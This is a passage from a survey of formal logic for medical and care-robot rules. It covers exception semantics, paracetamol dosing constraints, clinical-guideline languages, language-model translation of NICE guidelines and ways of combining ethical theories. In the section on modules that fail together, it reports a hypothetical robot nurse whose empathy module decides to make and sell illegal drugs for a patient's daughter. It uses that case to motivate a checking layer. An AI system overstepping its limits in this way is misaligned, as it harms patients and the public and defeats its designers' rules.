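The call comes five tocks after the fall, but R3 allows only four. The engineers have to change the design so that the robot drops the pasta at once. A kitchen trial might never have revealed the fault, because it appears only if the user falls while the robot is fetching something.

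In the counterexample, the robot learns whether the user assents only in the fifth minute, after the deadline for calling has passed. In the semantics of Feng and colleagues, a program reads the measures at the moment of the trigger, which for R3 is the fall, before the robot can have asked anything. Either way, the rule needs an extra step in which the robot asks whether the user assents, with a deadline for the answer.

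The checker also counts time only in whole minutes, or tocks. If the user falls just after one tock and the robot calls just before the fifth tock after that, nearly five minutes have passed but the checker counts four. Engineers can choose a shorter unit, but the checker then has more steps to explore. Other tools can turn a verified RoboChart design into code, which reduces the risk that programmers introduce new errors. The proof still covers only the diagram, so it doesn't rule out physical failures such as the robot getting stuck on a rug.

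### How to read "unless"

Both kinds of check depend on what "unless" means, and the researchers do not agree about it. Troquard and colleagues start with ordinary English. If someone says "the nurse will come unless the ward is busy", we tend to infer that the nurse will not come if the ward is busy. But the speaker can add "and even then she may look in later" without contradiction, so the inference is not part of the meaning. Following the philosopher W. V. O. Quine, they define the words like this:

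- "p unless q" means: not q implies p.
- "p unless q, in which case r" means: (not q implies p) and (q implies r).

A longer rule needs brackets. They put each new exception inside the one before it, so the curtain rule becomes:

1. (asks and dressed) implies open.
2. (asks and not dressed and not distressed) implies (closed and explain).
3. (asks and not dressed and distressed) implies open.

Here "open" means that the robot has a duty to open the curtains, and "closed" means that it has a duty to keep them closed. Any ordinary solver can work with these formulas, and Troquard and colleagues also ran the rule in two logic-programming languages. However, their translation uses separate variables for the two duties, so a solver finds no contradiction if one rule requires open curtains and another requires closed ones. For the solver to detect this conflict, the programmer has to add "not (open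 and closed)", which takes the place of SDL's no-conflict axiom.

Calinescu and colleagues instead read a series of exceptions so that the outermost true one applies, whether or not the earlier ones are true. In a footnote, Troquard and colleagues mention the corresponding way of placing the brackets. The choice makes no difference to the curtains, because a distressed user who is fully dressed gets open curtains on both readings.

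It does matter in the rehabilitation centre that De Sanctis, Filippone and colleagues (2026), in *Runtime Enforcement for Operationalizing Ethics in Autonomous Systems*, use as their example. A robot supervises the exercises of patients with diabetes. If a patient is not exercising, it waits a minute and shows the next exercise. The rule has three exceptions, in this order:

1. If the patient has done too few repetitions, encourage them.
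2. If it has already encouraged them, ask on its screen how they are and what they would like.
3. If the exercises have caused a physical problem, suspend the session and alert a nurse.

A patient may have done every repetition and now have knee pain. With the nested brackets, the robot checks only the first exception, which does not apply because the patient has not done too few repetitions, so it shows the next exercise. If the outermost true exception determines the action, the robot alerts the nurse.

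De Sanctis and colleagues want the nested reading. They put the physical check last so that the robot does not interrupt a session when a patient merely lacks motivation, and they leave severe problems to the robot's main program. This design is defensible, though it might not suit a patient with a sore knee and a full set of repetitions. The danger comes when a hospital copies a rule from one tool into another, because this changes the robot's duty without changing the rule's wording.

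Assadi and Inverardi (2026), in *Fuzzy Representation of Norms*, want to drop "unless" altogether. They point out that Quine's definition makes "p unless q" equivalent to "p or q", and that this becomes ambiguous with two exceptions. A rule for DAISY, the triage system, shows what can go wrong. The robot should not examine patients of a certain religion, unless the user directs otherwise, unless there is a medical emergency. There are two ways to write this with "or":

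- no examination or directed or emergency
- (no examination or directed) and (no examination or emergency)

Either exception lifts the ban under the first formula, but the second requires both, so an unconscious patient who has given no direction gets no examination. The objection holds for "unless" alone. It is weaker against the full construction of Troquard and colleagues, where "in which case" specifies what follows from each exception and the order of the exceptions matters.

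Assadi and Inverardi prefer a chain of IF, THEN and ELSE. Under their curtain rule, the robot opens the curtains if the user is dressed. If the user is undressed, it keeps them closed unless the user is highly distressed, in which case it opens them. This gives the same result as Troquard and colleagues' rule for all four combinations of dress and distress. But the new version no longer includes the user's request, so read literally, it requires the robot to open the curtains whenever the user is dressed.

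Programmers also cannot copy the old conditions into the new form unchanged. Under the rule "If the user asks, open the curtains, else if the user is undressed, keep them closed", the robot opens the curtains for an undressed user who asks, because a program reaches the "else" only when the first condition fails. Whatever the notation, hospital staff could avoid most of these problems by writing out a table of cases and approving the robot's action in each.

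### What the robot can tell

All these checks assume that the robot knows whether the user is dressed, distressed or willing. In *Designing robots that do no harm*, Hutler, Rieder and colleagues (2023) argue that difficulties like getting this information make even nonmaleficence, the simplest principle of medical ethics, hard to build into a machine. They chose this principle because hardly anyone disputes that a medical robot should follow it. A designer still has to make the robot detect harms and dangers, decide which of them it is responsible for, and specify which kinds of harm count.

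ALMI raises each of these difficulties. The robot may mistake a user stretching on the carpet for one who has fallen. If the user falls in the bathroom while the robot is in the kitchen, someone must already have decided whether the robot's job includes watching the bathroom. An ambulance the user did not want can also do harm, because they may have to pay for it or may lose confidence that they can live alone.

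Hutler and colleagues add a condition for the people who use such robots, the Partnership Principle. A person may give a task to an autonomous robot only if they know or reasonably believe that the robot will not violate the person's own obligations in carrying it out. A nurse who lets a robot watch for falls is still bound by the duty not to harm the patient, so the nurse needs both a proof that R2 and R3′ are compatible and evidence of how often the robot fails to notice a fall.

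Calinescu and colleagues accept much of this. Their process starts from the robot's capabilities so that no rule depends on something the robot cannot detect. If a repair needs a new capability, as R3′ does, the engineers have to add it or give up the rule, and possibly the project. The researchers concede that working out what a user intends can take more computing power than a robot has. Someone also has to decide how often the robot should ask for consent again, because a person's consent may hold for weeks while the robot updates its picture of the room several times a second.

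Assadi and Inverardi answer with fuzzy logic, in which a statement can be true to a degree between 0 and 1. Users score types of clothing and set a threshold for being dressed. In their example, a top scores 0.4, trousers 0.5 and a nightgown 0.8, and the threshold is 0.8. Someone in a top and trousers (0.9) counts as dressed, but someone in a sock and a hat (0.23) does not. This is a sensible way to let people decide what they are happy to be seen in.

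This approach works less well for distress, which they estimate from age, blood pressure, temperature and heart rate. For a 40-year-old, a pulse counts as high above 180 beats a minute. A resident crying quietly with a pulse of 85 would score between low and medium, and one who had just climbed the stairs might score higher. The scores give "highly distressed" a precise definition, but don't establish that the robot is measuring distress.

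De Sanctis and colleagues' robot uses a smartwatch to measure heart rate and glucose and a camera to count repetitions. When encouragement has failed, it asks the patient, which for many purposes is better than guessing from a pulse. The researchers tested, in simulation and on a real robot, a program that enforces the rules while the robot runs, and found that it kept to the rules with almost no delay. The program can take new rules without being rebuilt, so staff could correct a bad one quickly, but it still acts on whatever sensor readings and patient answers it receives.

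When a robot lacks information, its rule should fail in the safer direction. In the logic programs of Troquard and colleagues, any unrecorded fact counts as false. A robot with no record of whether the user is dressed therefore treats the user as undressed and, unless it has recorded distress, leaves the curtains closed, which is a harmless mistake. Under R3, the same convention stopped the robot from calling an ambulance because it had no record of assent. Under R3′, the risk is that the robot wrongly records userResponsive as true. If it mistakes a groan or a voice on the television for an answer, it is forbidden to call for one minute, and no rule requires it to call after that. The exception could instead depend on the user saying no, so that the robot would have to call whenever it heard nothing it could understand.

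## Dosing rules and clinical guidelines as executable logic, 1994 to 2026

The rules for home-care robots like ALMI mostly concern one event, such as a fall, and a response within minutes. A robot that hands out medicines also has to track the doses each patient has had over the past day. Paracetamol is a convenient first example because its official limits are short and public. According to the NHS's *Paracetamol for adults*, a dose is one or two 500 mg tablets, with at least four hours between doses and no more than eight tablets in 24 hours.

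A patient who takes none of the drug stays within those limits. The duty to give it comes from a prescription. Suppose a doctor has prescribed two tablets at 08:00, 12:00, 18:00 and 22:00, and the ward allows an hour for each round. *Paracetamol*, published by the Irish health service (HSE), covers what to do after a mistake.

Let k be the number of tablets the robot is about to give. Let "total" be the number the patient has had from any source in the past 24 hours, and "limit" the most the patient may have in that time, normally 8.

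| | Rule | What it needs |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | k > 2 implies Fo(give k) | arithmetic |
| 2 | (last dose under 4 hours ago) implies Fo(give k) | time |
| 3 | total + k > limit implies Fo(give k) | time, arithmetic |
| 4 | (a dose is due) implies Ob(give it within 1 hour), unless the patient refuses or another rule forbids it | time, exceptions |
| 5 | (a dose was missed and the next is at least 4 hours away) implies Ob(give it now), with the exceptions in rule 4 | time, exceptions, a duty after a breach |
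| 6 | (a dose was missed and the next is under 4 hours away) implies Ob(skip it) | time, a duty after a breach |
| 7 | (the patient took one or two extra tablets and total ≤ limit) implies Fo(give k) for 24 hours | time, arithmetic, a duty after a breach |
| 8 | total > limit implies Ob(tell a doctor at once) | time, arithmetic, a duty after a breach |

The HSE advises people to skip a missed dose if it is "nearly time" for the next one, which is too vague for a program to apply. Four hours before the next dose is a natural threshold, because taking the missed dose any later would delay the next one.

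SDL cannot represent clock times or numbers, so a program must calculate the total dose and the hours since the last dose before any deontic reasoning starts. Rules 5 to 8 are contrary-to-duty obligations, but rules 5 and 6 avoid the contradiction that arises in the case of Chisholm's surgeon. A duty to give the noon dose by 13:00 and a duty to skip it at 15:00 can both hold because they apply at different times.

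Rule 3 is the easiest to get wrong. If a programmer resets the count at midnight, the robot could give two tablets at 10:00, 14:00, 18:00 and 22:00, and two more at 02:00 and 06:00. Each calendar day stays within eight tablets and every gap is four hours, but the patient has had twelve tablets in 20 hours. The count therefore always has to cover the past 24 hours, but leave out a dose given exactly 24 hours ago, or a patient on the full dose could never have the morning tablets on time.

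### One day on the ward

The patient in this example weighs 70 kg, has healthy kidneys and had no paracetamol the day before.

| Time | What happens | Total afterwards | Rules that apply |
|---|---|---|---|
| 08:00 | A dose is due and the robot gives 2 tablets | 2 | 4 |
| 12:00 | A dose is due, but the patient is away having a scan | 2 | 4, unfulfilled at 13:00 |
| 13:30 | The patient returns and the robot gives 2 tablets | 4 | 5, since the next dose is 4½ hours away |
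| 18:00 | A dose is due and the robot gives 2 tablets | 6 | 4 |
| 20:00 | The patient forgets the last dose and takes 2 tablets from a handbag | 8 | 7, after a breach of 2 |
| 22:00 | A dose is due and the robot withholds it | 8 | 2, 3 and 7 all forbid it |

Rule 2's ban on another dose ends at midnight, and Rule 3's ends at 08:00, 24 hours after the first two tablets were taken. Rule 7 forbids paracetamol until 20:00, twelve hours longer than the ordinary limits require.

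Rule 4 needs its exception for other rules because, on an evening like this, the robot would otherwise have both a duty to give the 22:00 dose and a duty to withhold it. A test in which everybody took their tablets on time would never reveal this conflict.

The robot can withhold the dose only if it knows about the handbag. Otherwise, its records show six tablets and a last dose at 18:00, and it can prove that it ought to give two more at 22:00. The proof is valid, but the patient will then have taken ten tablets in the past day, and rule 8 applies without anyone knowing.

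A patient who has taken paracetamol and is still in pain at 22:00 might ask for ibuprofen. The NHS permits adults to take the two drugs together if they need to, while Ireland's HSE tells people not to unless their GP advises it. If a programmer put both rules into one rule set for patients whose GP has given no advice, a prover would report a contradiction. Somebody would then have to choose between the rules, since nothing in either gives it priority.

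### Patients who weigh less than 50 kilograms

Low body weight reduces the daily limit. *Prescribing weight-adjusted oral paracetamol in adults* (Shah, 2022) sets a maximum of 2 g for patients of 40 kg or less, 3 g for those of 41 to 49 kg, and 4 g for those over 50 kg. In 500 mg tablets, the limit in rule 3 becomes 4, 6 or 8. Poor kidney function also raises the minimum interval in rule 2 to six hours. The example prescription would then be impossible to follow, because two of its gaps between doses are only four hours.

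Shah's bands leave out some weights, such as 40.5 kg and exactly 50 kg. A pharmacist would choose the nearest band, but a robot with a digital scale would find no limit, and rule 3 would never apply. A solver can find these gaps if someone queries it for a weight without a limit.

The solver cannot determine which band is right, and local rules have differed. NHS Telford and Wrekin's *Oral paracetamol prescribing guideline* (2018) put a 50 kg patient in the full-dose band. NHS Shropshire, Telford and Wrekin's *Paracetamol oral prescribing guideline* (2022) put the same patient in the band below. The 2022 guideline also has one column for patients of 33 kg or less and another for those of 41 kg or less, so a 30 kg patient fits both if they are read literally. The first column gives 15 mg per kilogram, or 450 mg, and the second gives 500 mg. People see at once that the first column takes priority,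 but a program needs a rule to establish that.

Most of the danger comes from not knowing the patient's weight. In *Jacqueline Green*, the coroner Emma Whitting (2025) describes how a 72-year-old hospital patient died in 2023 of liver failure caused by paracetamol. A night doctor who had not seen her and did not know her weight prescribed 1 g four times a day. Nurses estimated her weight at 44 kg the next day, and the day after that the hospital confirmed it was 33.6 kg. She continued to receive the full dose until that evening.

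At first the patient's weight was missing, and no logic could have supplied it. From the second day, the estimated weight, though wrong, was enough to show that the dose was too high, and a program that rechecked prescriptions whenever the record changed would have caught the error. The hospital has since stopped doctors from prescribing before someone enters a weight. Whitting points out that staff can still enter an estimate, and that there seem to be no alerts about liver damage in patients under 50 kg. Frimley ICB's *Paracetamol… is 1g four times a day suitable for all adults?* (2025) tells prescribers not to estimate weight.

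The wording of the exception also affects what happens when a patient's weight is missing. Under the rule "the limit is 8 unless the record shows a weight under 50 kg", a patient whom nobody has weighed gets the full dose. Under "the limit is 8 only when the record shows a weight of 50 kg or more", the robot has to ask for the weight first.

### Arden Syntax and PROforma

Programmers had been writing warnings of this kind for decades. The first attempts date from the early 1980s, and in 1994 George Hripcsak and colleagues published the rationale for Arden Syntax, a standard language for medical rules. *Knowledge-Based Query Construction Using the CDSS Knowledge Base for Efficient Evidence Retrieval* describes its modules, whose central part includes slots for data, evoke, logic and action. A module for low body weight might look like this:

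- *Data:* the patient's weight and the daily dose of paracetamol.
- *Evoke:* run when a doctor prescribes paracetamol or someone enters a new weight.
- *Logic:* the weight is under 50 kg and the daily dose is over 3 g.
- *Action:* warn the doctor and the nurse.

PROforma, which appeared a few years later, suits longer courses of care. *Evaluation of PROforma as a language for implementing medical guidelines* (Sutton, Taylor and Earle, 2006) describes its use for patients with high blood pressure. Pharmacies took the measurements, a PROforma program recommended further monitoring or a change of medicine, and a practitioner who could prescribe received the results.

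By 2003 there were many languages for encoding clinical guidelines. A well-known comparison of seven of them that year, which *What Role Can Process Mining Play in Recurrent Clinical Guidelines Issues?* summarises, found that all could represent a guideline as a plan that specifies which actions to take and when. None of the four Arden slots specifies how binding an action is. A programmer can write "must" in a warning message, but the program treats the word only as text.

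### "Must", "should" and "consider"

In NICE's *Interpreting the evidence and writing the guideline*, "must" is for legal duties and for cases where ignoring the recommendation would have serious consequences. "Offer" marks a strong recommendation and "consider" a weak one, and patients can decline whatever a doctor offers. These formulas would keep the differences for a scan:

| Wording | Formula |
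|---|---|
| The doctor must scan | Ob(scan), subject to the patient's consent |
| Offer a scan | Ob(offer the scan), unless the doctor records a reason not to |
| Consider a scan | Ob(think about a scan) and Pe(offer the scan) |

If a program turns all of them into Ob(scan), a doctor who considers a scan and decides against it has broken a rule, and so has a doctor whose patient refuses one. A consistency check will also report false conflicts, for example where a guideline asks the doctor to consider two treatments that nobody could have together. If everything becomes Pe(scan), those conflicts disappear, but a doctor who never offers anyone a scan no longer breaks a rule.

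"Do not offer" is just as easy to overstate. NICE may recommend against a treatment because it is harmful, because it is poor value, or because there is little evidence that it works. A flat prohibition doesn't distinguish the harmful treatments from the others.

Doctors disagree about what these words mean, so anyone who translates "consider" into a formula has to choose one meaning. In *To neutrally offer or strongly recommend?*, a study of Norwegian GPs, one GP discussing a guideline on testing for diabetes in pregnancy took "offer" to mean telling women that the test was available, while another thought that most of them should have it. In *Evidence-informed language*, a survey of medical students and specialists in German-speaking countries, strong recommendations had a fairly consistent effect on how often respondents intended to treat, while weak ones produced widely varying intentions.

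A translator also cannot rely on the verb alone. NHS 111 Wales' *Paracetamol for adults* reads "You must wait at least 4 hours", while the English page reads "leave at least 4 hours". The two services surely mean the same thing, but a program that searched for "must" would grade the two instructions differently.

The Transition-based Medical Recommendation model (TMR) distinguishes grades of recommendation by giving each recommendation a deontic strength from −1 to 1. "Must" is 1, "should" 0.5, "may" 0, "should not" −0.5 and "must not" −1. Čyras and Oliveira (2019), in *Resolving Conflicts in Clinical Guidelines using Argumentation*, add a method for reasoning about patients who have several illnesses and therefore fall under several guidelines.

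In one example, a guideline recommends an anti-inflammatory painkiller to reduce blood clotting ("should"), and another advises against aspirin because it increases bleeding in the gut ("should not"). Aspirin is an anti-inflammatory painkiller, so the two guidelines conflict for a patient with gut bleeding. The doctor could give ibuprofen instead. If the hospital has only aspirin, the decision depends on the patient's preference, or on the doctor's priorities if the patient has none.

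The strengths cannot settle this conflict, because 0.5 and −0.5 are equally strong. A bleeding patient who insists on aspirin also probably should not get it, since the right to refuse treatment does not include a right to demand it. The numbers are fine for ranking, but a program that added them would treat two "shoulds" as a "must". McCusker and colleagues instead use the categories recommended, optional and discouraged, but these have no grade for a true "must", such as the six-hour interval for patients with poor kidney function.

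### NICE guidelines as answer set programs

Translating guidelines by hand is slow, so researchers now have language models do it. Gupta, Prociuk and colleagues (2026), in *Automatic Conversion of NICE Guidelines to an Executable Computational Model*, chose answer set programming (ASP) as the target language. In ASP people write if-then rules, and a solver works out which sets of conclusions, called answer sets, fit all of them together. The conclusion comes first, and the sign ":-" means "if":

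> offer("pancreatic protocol CT") :- have("obstructive jaundice")

A rule with nothing before the sign is a constraint, which rules out any answer set in which all its conditions hold. A rule can also offer a choice. If a guideline recommends one kind of scan "and/or" another, the solver returns three answer sets, one for each scan alone and one for both.

Gupta and colleagues used the model Claude Opus 4.5 in three steps. It first listed the medical terms in a guideline, then the relations between them, such as "offer" and "have", and finally wrote the rules. Each prompt contained six worked examples from the pancreatic cancer guideline. The researchers reused these examples unchanged for lung cancer to see how well the method transferred. Three clinicians compared every rule with the original text.

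The model produced 40 rules for pancreatic cancer and 56 for lung cancer, all valid ASP. The clinicians judged 54.8% of the lung cancer translations correct. A simpler one-step method using the same examples scored 58.2%, but the difference was not statistically significant. The three-step method did better on pancreatic cancer, the source of the examples. Without examples, the model wrote no valid programs.

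The model's most common mistake was to leave something out, such as the word "urgent". It also failed to represent "before" in an instruction to offer a scan before draining the bile duct. It rarely invented content, and did so only once for pancreatic cancer, when it replaced an ordinary scan with a specialised one. Some sentences yielded no rule, including one about what every regional cancer alliance should have, which does not concern an individual patient.

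In a second test, the model converted 20 descriptions of pancreatic cancer patients into facts, and a solver applied the rules to those facts. Oncologists had based the descriptions on real cases. On average, 89% of the recommendations the system made were right, and it found 77% of those it should have made. It missed at least one recommendation for 12 of the 20 patients, and only six patients got a complete and correct set. Gupta and colleagues attribute most of these errors to patient facts that the model had left out or added, not to the rules. The 20 cases tested only about 64% of the rules.

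Gupta and colleagues do not consider the system ready for clinics. They warn that incomplete records could trigger the wrong rules, because ASP treats an unrecorded fact as false, as do the logic programs of Troquard and colleagues. A translated NICE guideline would also probably not stop an overdose, because NICE guidelines normally refer prescribers to a separate reference book, the British National Formulary, for doses.

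These programs keep the grades of recommendation only as labels. The solver derives "offer" and "consider" in the same way, and no rule makes one weaker than the other. "Do not offer" becomes a constraint. If another rule derives "offer" for the same test and patient, the program has no answer set and gives no recommendations for that patient, even about other tests or treatments. In SDL, by contrast, a contradiction makes everything obligatory.

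The prompts also contain the rule

> offered(X) :- offer(X)

where "offered" stands for a procedure that has already taken place. So once the program recommends a scan, it counts the scan as done, even if the patient has declined it. In the worked example this does no harm, because the next step also requires a finding from the scan. In a rule without that second condition, it would.

*Modeling Deontic Modal Logic in ASP* (2025) helps to explain the mistake of treating a duty as a fact. Whatever is necessary is true, so a program can encode "necessarily p" as p. Obligation resembles necessity, but people don't always do what they ought to do, so encoding "p is obligatory" as p loses the distinction between what they should do and what they actually do. The paper instead starts from rules with separate markers for what is obligatory, permissible and impermissible, and translates those into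 answer set programming (ASP).

### Who should carry out the guideline

A language model can read and follow the rules, or an ordinary program can run them. *More Reasoning Is Not Always Better* (Lu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) compares the two approaches. In its system, MedDEx, a language model reads the patient's record and fills in a fixed list of facts. A program then calculates the cancer's stage and selects the matching part of the guideline, from which the model writes the treatment plan. GPT-6-Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 helped write the program's rules, which the researchers tested and reviewed.

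The clearest comparison used lung cancer cases with nine possible treatment scenarios. The model and the program got identical facts, including the correct stage, and the researchers measured how often each chose the scenario in the clinicians' own plan. Each row for the model adds something to the one before:

| Who chose the scenario | Exact agreement |
|---|---|
| Model with a list of the scenarios | 38.3% |
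| Model with the guideline's selection rules as well | 59.5% |
| Model that also reasoned step by step | 58.3% |
| Model that also had nine worked examples | 35.4% |
| Program | 79.9% |

The gap was widest for cancers that had spread, where the program reached 86.8% and the model never exceeded 52.1%. Both had the same facts, so the gap reflects errors of inference. The step-by-step model found the right broad group of scenarios as often as the program, 94.2% of the time, but made errors in the details.

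On a different benchmark, which used multiple-choice questions, the program beat the best competing method by less than half a percentage point. However, it called the model only about twice per case, compared with about 21 times for a method in which several models discuss the patient.

Lu and colleagues tested only small models, with seven or eight billion parameters, so the results don't show how well the large models that helped write the rules would have followed them. Some of the program's disagreements with the clinicians may not be errors, since a doctor can have good reason to depart from a recommendation.

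The program's performance depended on the quality of its facts. In another test, the researchers kept its rules the same but gave it only a free-text summary and the model's own guess at the stage. Agreement fell from 67.0% with the full system to 24.7%. The rules had beaten the model by 20 points, but with this poorer input they did worse than most of the model's attempts.

### Translating ethical arguments into four logics

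Guidelines contain few explicit ethical arguments. In *Logic-Parametric Neuro-Symbolic NLI*, Farjami, Redondi and Valentino (2026) had language models translate such arguments into different logics. They wrote 103 short cases, 47 of which use patterns typical of bioethics, such as a conflict between two prima facie duties. Each case has premises, a conclusion and an explanation meant to connect them.

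GPT-4o and a DeepSeek model translated the cases into four logics:

- first-order logic, which has no operators for duty;
- KD, which is another name for SDL;
- a conditional logic that ranks worlds from better to worse, as Hansson's does;
- a logic by José Carmo and Andrew Jones that separates what ought ideally to happen from what ought to happen after a breach.

The prover Isabelle then tried to derive the conclusion. If it failed, the model used the failed step to revise the explanation and tried again, up to three times.

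GPT-4o with KD did best, completing 80 of the 103 cases (77.67%). KD also required the fewest revisions. First-order logic led to fewer syntax errors and did best on common-sense reasoning, but the deontic logics did better on bioethics. One reason is that KD already contains the step from "obligatory" to "permitted", which a model working in first-order logic has to add as a premise.

The simplest deontic logic scored highest, even though it handles violated duties poorly. The score counts finished proofs, and a simple logic gives a model fewer chances to make a mistake. The score does not measure whether the added premises are acceptable.

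In one case, a patient who is severely confused by fever refuses a simple, life-saving treatment, and the conclusion to prove is that you ought to give it. The explanation establishes that the refusal is not autonomous and so no longer counts against treatment, but this does not establish a duty to treat. With KD, GPT-4o added the missing premise that you ought to treat when the benefit is the primary consideration and the reason against treatment no longer holds.

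Many doctors would accept this in an emergency, but it is a new norm, which the model added because the proof needed it. The hospital in the night-ward example might decide not to write a norm of this kind. Farjami and colleagues check that the premises don't contradict each other, but a consistent premise can still be wrong, so a hospital that used such a system would need people to approve every premise the model adds.

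### What a prover can and cannot catch

Mistakes can enter when someone translates the guideline, when someone records the facts, or when someone draws the conclusion. A correct prover or solver removes only those of the last kind. It can also find some faults in the rules, as these examples show:

| Mistake | Where it arises | Can a prover or solver find it? |
|---|---|---|
| No limit for a patient of exactly 50 kg | the original rule | Yes, if someone asks whether every weight has a limit |
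| "8 tablets" becomes "8 doses" | translation | Yes, indirectly |
| "In 24 hours" becomes "since midnight" | translation | Not from the rules alone |
| "Aged 60 and over" becomes "over 60" | translation | Not from the rules alone |
| Nobody records the tablets from the handbag | facts | No |
| The facts and rules are right but the model picks the wrong scenario | inference | Yes, by deriving the answer itself |

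A test for redundant rules would flag the mistaken limit of eight doses in 24 hours, because four-hour gaps already allow at most six. A person might then notice the error. The rule that resets at midnight passes the tests for redundancy and contradiction, but it still permits twelve tablets in 20 hours.

The error about age comes from one of Gupta and colleagues' prompts, in which the worked example uses "over 60" although the guideline includes people aged exactly 60. Claude still wrote the rule correctly. If it had copied the example, a 60-year-old with weight loss and back pain would have missed a recommendation to consider an urgent scan, and every proof would still have been valid. The clinicians could have caught this only by comparing the rule with the guideline or testing it on a patient aged exactly 60.

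A hospital could also have two people translate the same guideline separately, then use a solver to find a case where their versions disagree. If one wrote "in any 24 hours" and the other "since midnight", the solver would return a schedule like the one with six doses between 10:00 and 06:00, and a pharmacist could see immediately which version was wrong. The method fails if both translations misread the guideline in the same way, which is more likely if copies of one language model produce them.

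## Combining rules from different ethical theories, 2006 to 2026

A hospital may want its robots to follow rules from more than one ethical theory. In 2006, Bringsjord and colleagues suggested a utilitarian approach to painkiller doses and a deontological one to mercy killing, but they gave the idea only one sentence and no formulas. Such a combination works only if the rules are consistent and produce a verdict in every case the robot meets, and if people find the verdicts acceptable. A theorem prover can test consistency and search for cases without a verdict, but it cannot determine whether a verdict is acceptable.

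### Pairing the four codes

Bringsjord and colleagues queried their intensive-care codes one at a time, but the same formulas also show what happens when two codes apply at once. J is the harsh utilitarian code and O is the common-sense one, and J* and O* extend J and O to the other robot.

| Codes in force | R1 ought to | R2 ought to | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| J and J* | end life support | delay the drug | −!! (worst) |
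| O and O* | continue life support | give the drug on time | +!! (best) |
| J and O | end life support | give the drug on time | −! (second worst) |
| J and O* | do both | give the drug on time | contradiction |
| J* and O | end life support | do both | contradiction |
| J* and O* | do both | do both | contradiction |

J and O are consistent because they govern different robots, and together they determine what each robot does. Under the combined rules, R1 kills H1 for her organs and R2 brings H2 the painkiller on time. A prover would find no contradiction in these rules.

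The 2006 method selects a code by checking whether it implies the best outcome. A contradiction implies everything, so all three contradictory pairs would pass this check, even though they also imply the worst outcome.

The blend suggested in 2006 is not one of these pairs, because it would combine only the second half of J*, which delays the drug to save money, with the second half of O*, which keeps H1 on life support. Those halves are consistent and lead to the second-best outcome, but J* also contains J, which requires the killing. Overseers who want to mix theories therefore have to combine individual rules rather than whole codes.

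### A dose that kills

Suppose the overseers write two rules:

- *Dosing:* if dose d has the highest expected utility, then Ob(give d).
- *Killing:* Fo(kill).

Expected utility weights the value of each possible result by its probability, as the program Jeremy did with pleasure. These invented scores are for two patients:

| Dose | Patient with a broken hip | Dying patient in pain that drugs barely relieve |
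|---|---|---|
| Standard | 8 | −8 |
| High | 5 | −4 |
| Fatal | −100 | 0 |

The patient with the broken hip gets the standard dose, and the killing rule never comes into play. The two rules are consistent as long as they govern separate acts. For the dying patient, who otherwise faces days of agony, the fatal dose scores highest:

1. Ob(give the fatal dose), from the dosing rule.
2. Ob(giving the fatal dose implies kill), because the dose kills in ideal worlds too.
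3. Ob(kill), from lines 1 and 2 by the distribution axiom.
4. Ob(not kill), from the killing rule. This contradicts line 3.

Line 2 is easy to leave out. Like the outcome rules that Furbach and colleagues copied, "the fatal dose kills" needs an Ob in front of it to hold in ideal worlds. Without the Ob, the two rules pass the consistency test even though nobody could obey both.

The simplest fix is to separate the rules' domains, so that the dosing rule covers only doses that do not kill. The overseers then have to decide how much risk counts as killing. If any chance of death counts, the ban will forbid many useful treatments. If only certain death counts, the robot will decide by arithmetic whether to give a dose with a 90% chance of killing. Separate domains also leave gaps. Neither rule covers a patient who refuses a ventilator, so a robot that acts only on proofs would have to stop and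 ask.

### Modules that fail only together

Programs from different companies can also clash. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord (2015), in *Ethical Regulation of Robots Must Be Embedded in Their Operating Systems*, imagine a robot nurse in 2084 whose owner has installed an empathy module. One of its patients is dying of leukaemia and will leave a six-year-old daughter with nobody to support her. The robot finds his recording of a television drama in which a chemistry teacher with cancer makes and sells illegal drugs to provide for his family. The module decides that the robot should make and sell drugs to provide for the daughter.

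To prevent this, Govindarajulu and Bringsjord want every robot's operating system to include an *ethical substrate*, a layer between all the higher-level software and the robot's sensors and motors. Ideally, it would check every planned action and every change to the software. Each software module has to come with lists of what it classes as obligatory, optional and forbidden, and of the information it holds. The module can use any method internally, even choosing at random.

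They demonstrate the idea with a simpler robot and these premises:

- *Empathy module:* the robot ought to take care of the patient's needs.
- *Information module:* the patient needs money, and the robot has no legal way to get any.
- *The robot's general knowledge:* taking care of someone who needs money means giving them money. To give money, the robot must have it. To have it, the robot must sell drugs or do something legal. Selling drugs is illegal.
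- *The designers' rule:* illegal acts are forbidden.

A local check combines one module with the robot's general knowledge and looks for a contradiction. Both modules pass this check. The substrate's global check combines all the premises, and the theorem prover SNARK finds a contradiction. Taking care of the patient implies giving money, which implies having money, which implies selling drugs, which is forbidden.

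The published formulas list "takes care of needs" among the robot's facts as well as its duties. The local check on the information module can therefore derive an illegal act, and it fails to detect the problem only because it omits the designers' rule. Adding that rule to every local check would have been enough to detect the problem in this example. A global check is still necessary to detect conflicts that arise only between modules.

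When the substrate finds a contradiction, it can reject the new module or look for the smallest change that makes the premises consistent. The size of a change does not reliably show whether it is ethical. The proof in this example uses eight premises, and dropping any one of them removes the contradiction, so dropping the ban on crime is as small a change as dropping the duty of care. People would have to mark some premises that the substrate must not change.

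### Putting one theory first

Under strict priority, the robot discards every dose that the rule against killing forbids, then chooses the best remaining dose. The dying patient gets the high dose, and the contradiction disappears because the robot has already discarded the fatal dose when it applies the dosing rule.

Kim, Hooker and Donaldson (2021), in *Taking Principles Seriously*, build a general system in this way. In their system, an action must pass three tests:

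- *Generalisation.* The agent can rationally believe that everyone with the same reasons could act in the same way without undermining those reasons. An ambulance driver who uses the siren on every trip to arrive sooner fails this test, because other drivers would start to ignore sirens.
- *Autonomy.* The action does not interfere with other people's ethical plans without their informed consent.
- *Utility.* The agent can rationally believe that no other available action that passes the first two tests would produce more total utility.

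The principles come from philosophy, and machine learning can supply the facts, such as how drivers react to sirens.

These tests might not forbid what the overseers intended to forbid. In one example, a driver brakes for a pedestrian although the car behind may crash into the driver's car. Braking passes the autonomy test because a crash is not certain, even if it is probable. By the same reasoning, a dose that would probably kill also passes, and only its low utility counts against it. Even a fatal dose does not violate autonomy if the patient gives informed consent. A deontological approach therefore does not necessarily ban mercy killing. If every available action fails one of the first two tests, the system gives no verdict.

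Other systems rank values instead of principles. Badea (2022), in *Have a Break from Making Decisions, Have a MARS*, sorts values into layers. The program adds up each action's scores within the top layer and moves down a layer only if there is a tie. The paper uses an old example in which Hal, a diabetic who has lost his insulin, could take some from the house of Carla, who is also diabetic. Taking it scores +1 for Hal's life, −1 for Carla's life and −1 for property, and leaving it scores the reverse. If Hal's life is alone in the top layer, Hal takes the insulin. If both lives share the top layer, the actions tie at 0, so the program moves down to property and Hal leaves the insulin.

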